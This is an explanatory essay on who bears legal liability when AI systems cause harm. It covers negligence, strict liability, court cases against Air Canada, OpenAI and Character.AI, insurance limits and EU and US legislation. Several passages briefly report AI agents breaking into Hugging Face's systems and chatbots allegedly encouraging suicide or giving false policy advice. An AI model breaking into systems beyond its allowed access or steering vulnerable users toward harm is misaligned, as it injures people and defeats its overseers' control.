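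Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands is to name people in advance who must watch for weaknesses in how an organisation works and either correct them or recommend changes. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two aims conflict. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can learn more about the company's models than any outsider but works for the company, while an independent reviewer such as METR depends on the company for much of its information.

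## Who pays when harm occurs

When safeguards fail and no legal rule applies, the victim bears the loss. The victim might be a child who goes to hospital after a chatbot recommends a second insulin injection. Liability rules can shift the loss to someone else, and a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

### What an injured person must prove

Three kinds of claim matter most for AI, and each requires the injured person to prove something different:

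- Negligence: the defendant owed the person a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this failure caused the harm.
- Product defect: a product was defective, and the defect caused the harm. The fault may lie in how the company made the product, in its design, or in a missing warning.
- Strict liability: the defendant's activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. The owner of a tiger is liable in this way in many places, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction*.

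In the insulin case, parents suing for negligence would have to show that a careful developer would have made the chatbot ask about the last injection. If they claimed instead that the product was defective, they could argue from the product alone that a safer design was available. Under strict liability, they would only need to show that the advice led to the injection and that the injection caused the child's collapse.

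The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for the risk that remains after a company has done everything reasonable. Suppose the developer added every sensible safeguard and 1 question in 20,000 still ended in a hospital admission. Nobody was careless, so negligence law leaves the loss with the family, whereas strict liability moves it to the developer. In cases about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which makes product liability close to negligence even though lawyers often call it strict.

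In negligence cases, courts also tend to examine small decisions and ignore large ones. After a car crash, according to an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether he should have bought a lighter car. The analysis predicts that courts will ask whether an AI company used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

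### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to refund him because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The airline in effect argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

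The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. It found that the airline had negligently failed to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows the simplest division of liability, in which the deployer pays the customer and the customer does not need to find out who built the chatbot.

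Other authorities have since rejected similar excuses. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and dismissed the defence that users can check the summaries themselves, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, as the website Humanoid Liability explains. A company there can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

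### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT coached him. Carrier Management (2025) reported that their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT did not cause his death, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted portions of his chats that needed more context.

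OpenAI also argued that any harm was at least partly due to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Futurism. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In product liability law, misuse is usually a good defence only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be hard for OpenAI to show, because it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and has safeguards meant especially for teenagers. Its argument about causation may be stronger, since a jury would have to decide what would have happened if the chatbot had answered differently.

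The case is still pending. California's courts have coordinated it with other suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model in a single proceeding in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In August 2026 the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. Four more people sued in October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the proceeding.

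Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same week, mainly for allegedly making false claims that its products were safe. Florida had brought a similar case in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but the penalties may not go to the families of people who died.

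The misuse defence does not help a company against claims from people who never used its product. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

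### The Character.AI suits

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those for product liability. According to the Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's case, the judge kept Google as a defendant because Garcia had sufficiently alleged that it significantly helped Character.AI and knew of the dangers.

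Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the app was defective. On 12 October, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Lawsuits were only part of the problem, as the company also told the court that its costs were high. Koebler (2026) reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that it was spending its cash quickly.

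Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company in the United States, and people with unpaid claims must share what is left with its other creditors. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, but that money will not go only to injured families. A family that has not settled could therefore prove its whole case and still receive only a fraction of the damages. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general have told the court any sale must address child safety and privacy.

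### What a $4 million safeguard is worth

A company's ability to pay also affects how careful it is beforehand. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, or an average of $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves that chance would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying if it costs $4 million a year.

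If an AI accident would cause $10 billion in harm, a safeguard that lowers its annual probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 cuts the expected damages from $10 million a year to $5 million. Under strict liability, a developer that can pay in full will buy the safeguard if it costs $4 million a year. But a developer with only $2 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard cuts its expected payments only from $2 million a year to $1 million. It will skip the safeguard, because it would be spending $4 million to save $1 million. If the accident then happens, the victims go without $8 billion of the compensation they are owed.

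In general, the developer buys the safeguard if

reduction in probability × the smaller of the harm and its assets > cost of the safeguard

The reduction here is 1 in 2,000, so the purchase makes sense only if the developer has at least $8 billion. Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". Steven Shavell analysed this problem in 1986.

Negligence law can sometimes lead a developer to buy a safeguard it would refuse under strict liability. If a court would find any developer without the safeguard careless, buying it removes the developer's liability altogether. A developer with $5 billion would then save $5 million a year by spending $4 million, so it would buy the safeguard. Under strict liability, the same developer would save only $2.5 million and would refuse. But the court has to know that the safeguard existed and was worth its cost. Even with the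 safeguard, harm would still average $5 million a year, and under negligence law the victims would bear it.

### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If the law required $10 billion of cover, an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $10 million a year without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The developer would buy the safeguard, because the $5 million premium plus $4 million for the safeguard is less than $10 million, and victims would receive full compensation. The law would have to compel the purchase, since a developer with $2 billion has little reason to pay $10 million a year to cover losses that would mostly fall on others. The insurer would also have to check that the safeguard was in use, because developers would save nothing by being careful if they all paid the same premium.

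The United States already does something similar for nuclear power. Reactor owners must carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and after a large accident they would all contribute to a shared fund that brings the total to about $16 billion. But the law caps their liability at about that amount, so the victims of an accident that cost more would depend on Congress for the rest.

Some insurers, by contrast, are moving to exclude AI from their cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion. Other insurers sell special AI policies, but the amount of cover is modest. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its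 sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of the harm in the example.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, because a flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of policyholders in the same week. House fires, by contrast, mostly happen separately, so premiums from thousands of undamaged houses can pay for one that burns. Tsalidis (2026) warns in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* of harm so large that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb it.

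Damages can't compensate the dead, and after a big enough disaster there might be no working court to award them. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. A company would then pay for extreme risks while it still had money and someone could sue it. But this works only if smaller accidents come first, and courts would have to estimate how likely the worse outcome had been.

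A regulator could instead require the $4 million safeguard in advance, and the developer's wealth would not matter. This is the strongest argument for regulating catastrophic risks before they cause harm. But the regulator has to know which safeguards work, and developers often know more about this than regulators do. For ordinary harms, which happen often enough for courts to learn from them, liability requires less foresight from officials.

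### How contracts move the loss

After paying a victim, a deployer may try to recover the money from its supplier, and their contract often decides whether it can. Suppose a hospital pays a developer $50,000 a year, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the hospital has to pay an injured family $2 million, it can recover at most $50,000, even if the developer was mostly at fault. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual users set a similar limit, the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months.

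A contract can also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of the other. Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers promise to cover many business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but generally do not cover injuries. Some deployers pass losses on to their own customers. For example, JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

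Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so a liability cap in the developer's terms doesn't stop an injured stranger from suing. But the cap can leave a small deployer to pay for a flaw it had no way to find. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the AI models. In July it published two model bills for American states that would void such clauses.

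One of them, described by the Future of Life Institute (2026) as a product liability bill, would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any of the companies responsible. Suppose a court awarded the customers of the furniture shop with the leaky agent $1 million and found the developer 60% responsible. If the shop went bankrupt, the customers could collect the full $1 million from the developer. This protects victims, but a rich developer would often end up paying for the carelessness of a business that used its AI.

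### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. A company that sells another firm's system under its own brand counts as the manufacturer.

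An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume either point if the claim is plausible and the technology makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, but it can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, but where it applies, victims bear the loss.

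The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a client whose AI agent loses his savings must rely on national law. Only natural persons can claim, which would exclude a company such as Hugging Face.

A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these other claims. Victims would still have had to prove fault. But courts could have ordered disclosure and presumed that a company's breach of the rules had caused the harm, according to the website AI Standard of Care. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

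The break-ins by AI agents have revived the argument. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei argued for a new European approach in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* But the centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree about whether to bring back the liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### American bills in both directions

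Congress has not passed a general law on liability for AI, so American cases depend mostly on state law. Several federal proposals would widen developers' liability:

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let both officials and private individuals sue developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- A draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, as the lawyer Kaitlyn Stone explains.
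- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford. This comes closest to covering the attack on Hugging Face.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models and what the models could do (VentureBeat, 2025). These disclosures could give a doctor better information about a diagnostic tool, but a patient who never saw them could lose the right to sue the developer over an error.

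State legislators are also divided. A Rhode Island bill of 2025 would have made developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. In California, the first version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by a private body a defence against injury claims. This would have rewarded careful developers if the certificate reliably showed care, but a lenient certifier could have sold the same defence to careless ones.

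### The argument over strict liability

By the autumn of 2026 strict liability had become one of the most widely discussed ways to make AI companies more careful. Its supporters often start from the fact, which AI companies themselves emphasise, that some risk will always remain. American law already imposes strict liability on "ultrahazardous" activities, such as blasting, that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this group because nobody can fully remove the danger it poses to digital infrastructure. Altman's statement that some accidents are unavoidable therefore strengthens the case for making his company pay for them.

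Supporters of strict liability also say that fault is hard to prove. To win a negligence case, Hugging Face might have to use evidence that OpenAI holds to show that a careful company would have run its monitors on the hacking tests. OpenAI could answer that it had checked its sandboxes. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to prove only that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost.

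The law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). One obstacle is that many courts do not apply the ultrahazardous rule, which imposes strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, to activities in common use. Chatbots are in common use, though training the most capable models is not.

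Critics object that strict liability could discourage AI that reduces harm overall. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 3 patients in 1,000 and an AI system misdiagnoses 1. If the developer pays for every error while doctors pay only for careless ones, the safer system may cost more to offer. The developer could raise the price to cover the damages, but then some patients would go without the better diagnosis.

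Kahn lists the effect on open models among the downsides. A nonprofit might publish a free model that brings its users $50 million a year in benefits and causes $10 million of harm. A company that sells access could pay the damages out of its fees, but a nonprofit with no income from the model couldn't, and might never publish it. Supporters can reply that publishing a model is a choice to give up control over it, and that strangers should not have to subsidise its users. Both points are sound, so legislators who want to keep useful open models might pay for some of the harm from a public fund.

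Strict liability for developers would help small firms, such as the clinics and shops that now accept liability for models they can't inspect. But a small developer might not be able to get insurance, and a reckless one might not care about being uninsured. In the earlier example, a developer that can pay in full expects to lose $10 million a year, while a start-up with $100 million expects to lose only $100,000 a year from the same model. Without compulsory insurance, strict liability could therefore make dangerous work cheapest for the companies least able to pay for the harm.

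Kahn also warns that strict liability might push AI companies to compete with their customers. A developer that must pay for a hospital's mistakes may prefer to run the medical service itself, so that it can control how people use the model and keep the revenue.

The Future of Life Institute's other model bill tries to avoid many of these problems by limiting strict liability to frontier developers whose models cause catastrophic harm. Most small firms and open projects would be exempt, and existing law would still cover ordinary accidents. The largest developers could probably pay $10 billion in damages for a cyberattack, so the threat of a lawsuit should influence them, but none could pay for the harm from a pandemic that killed millions of people.
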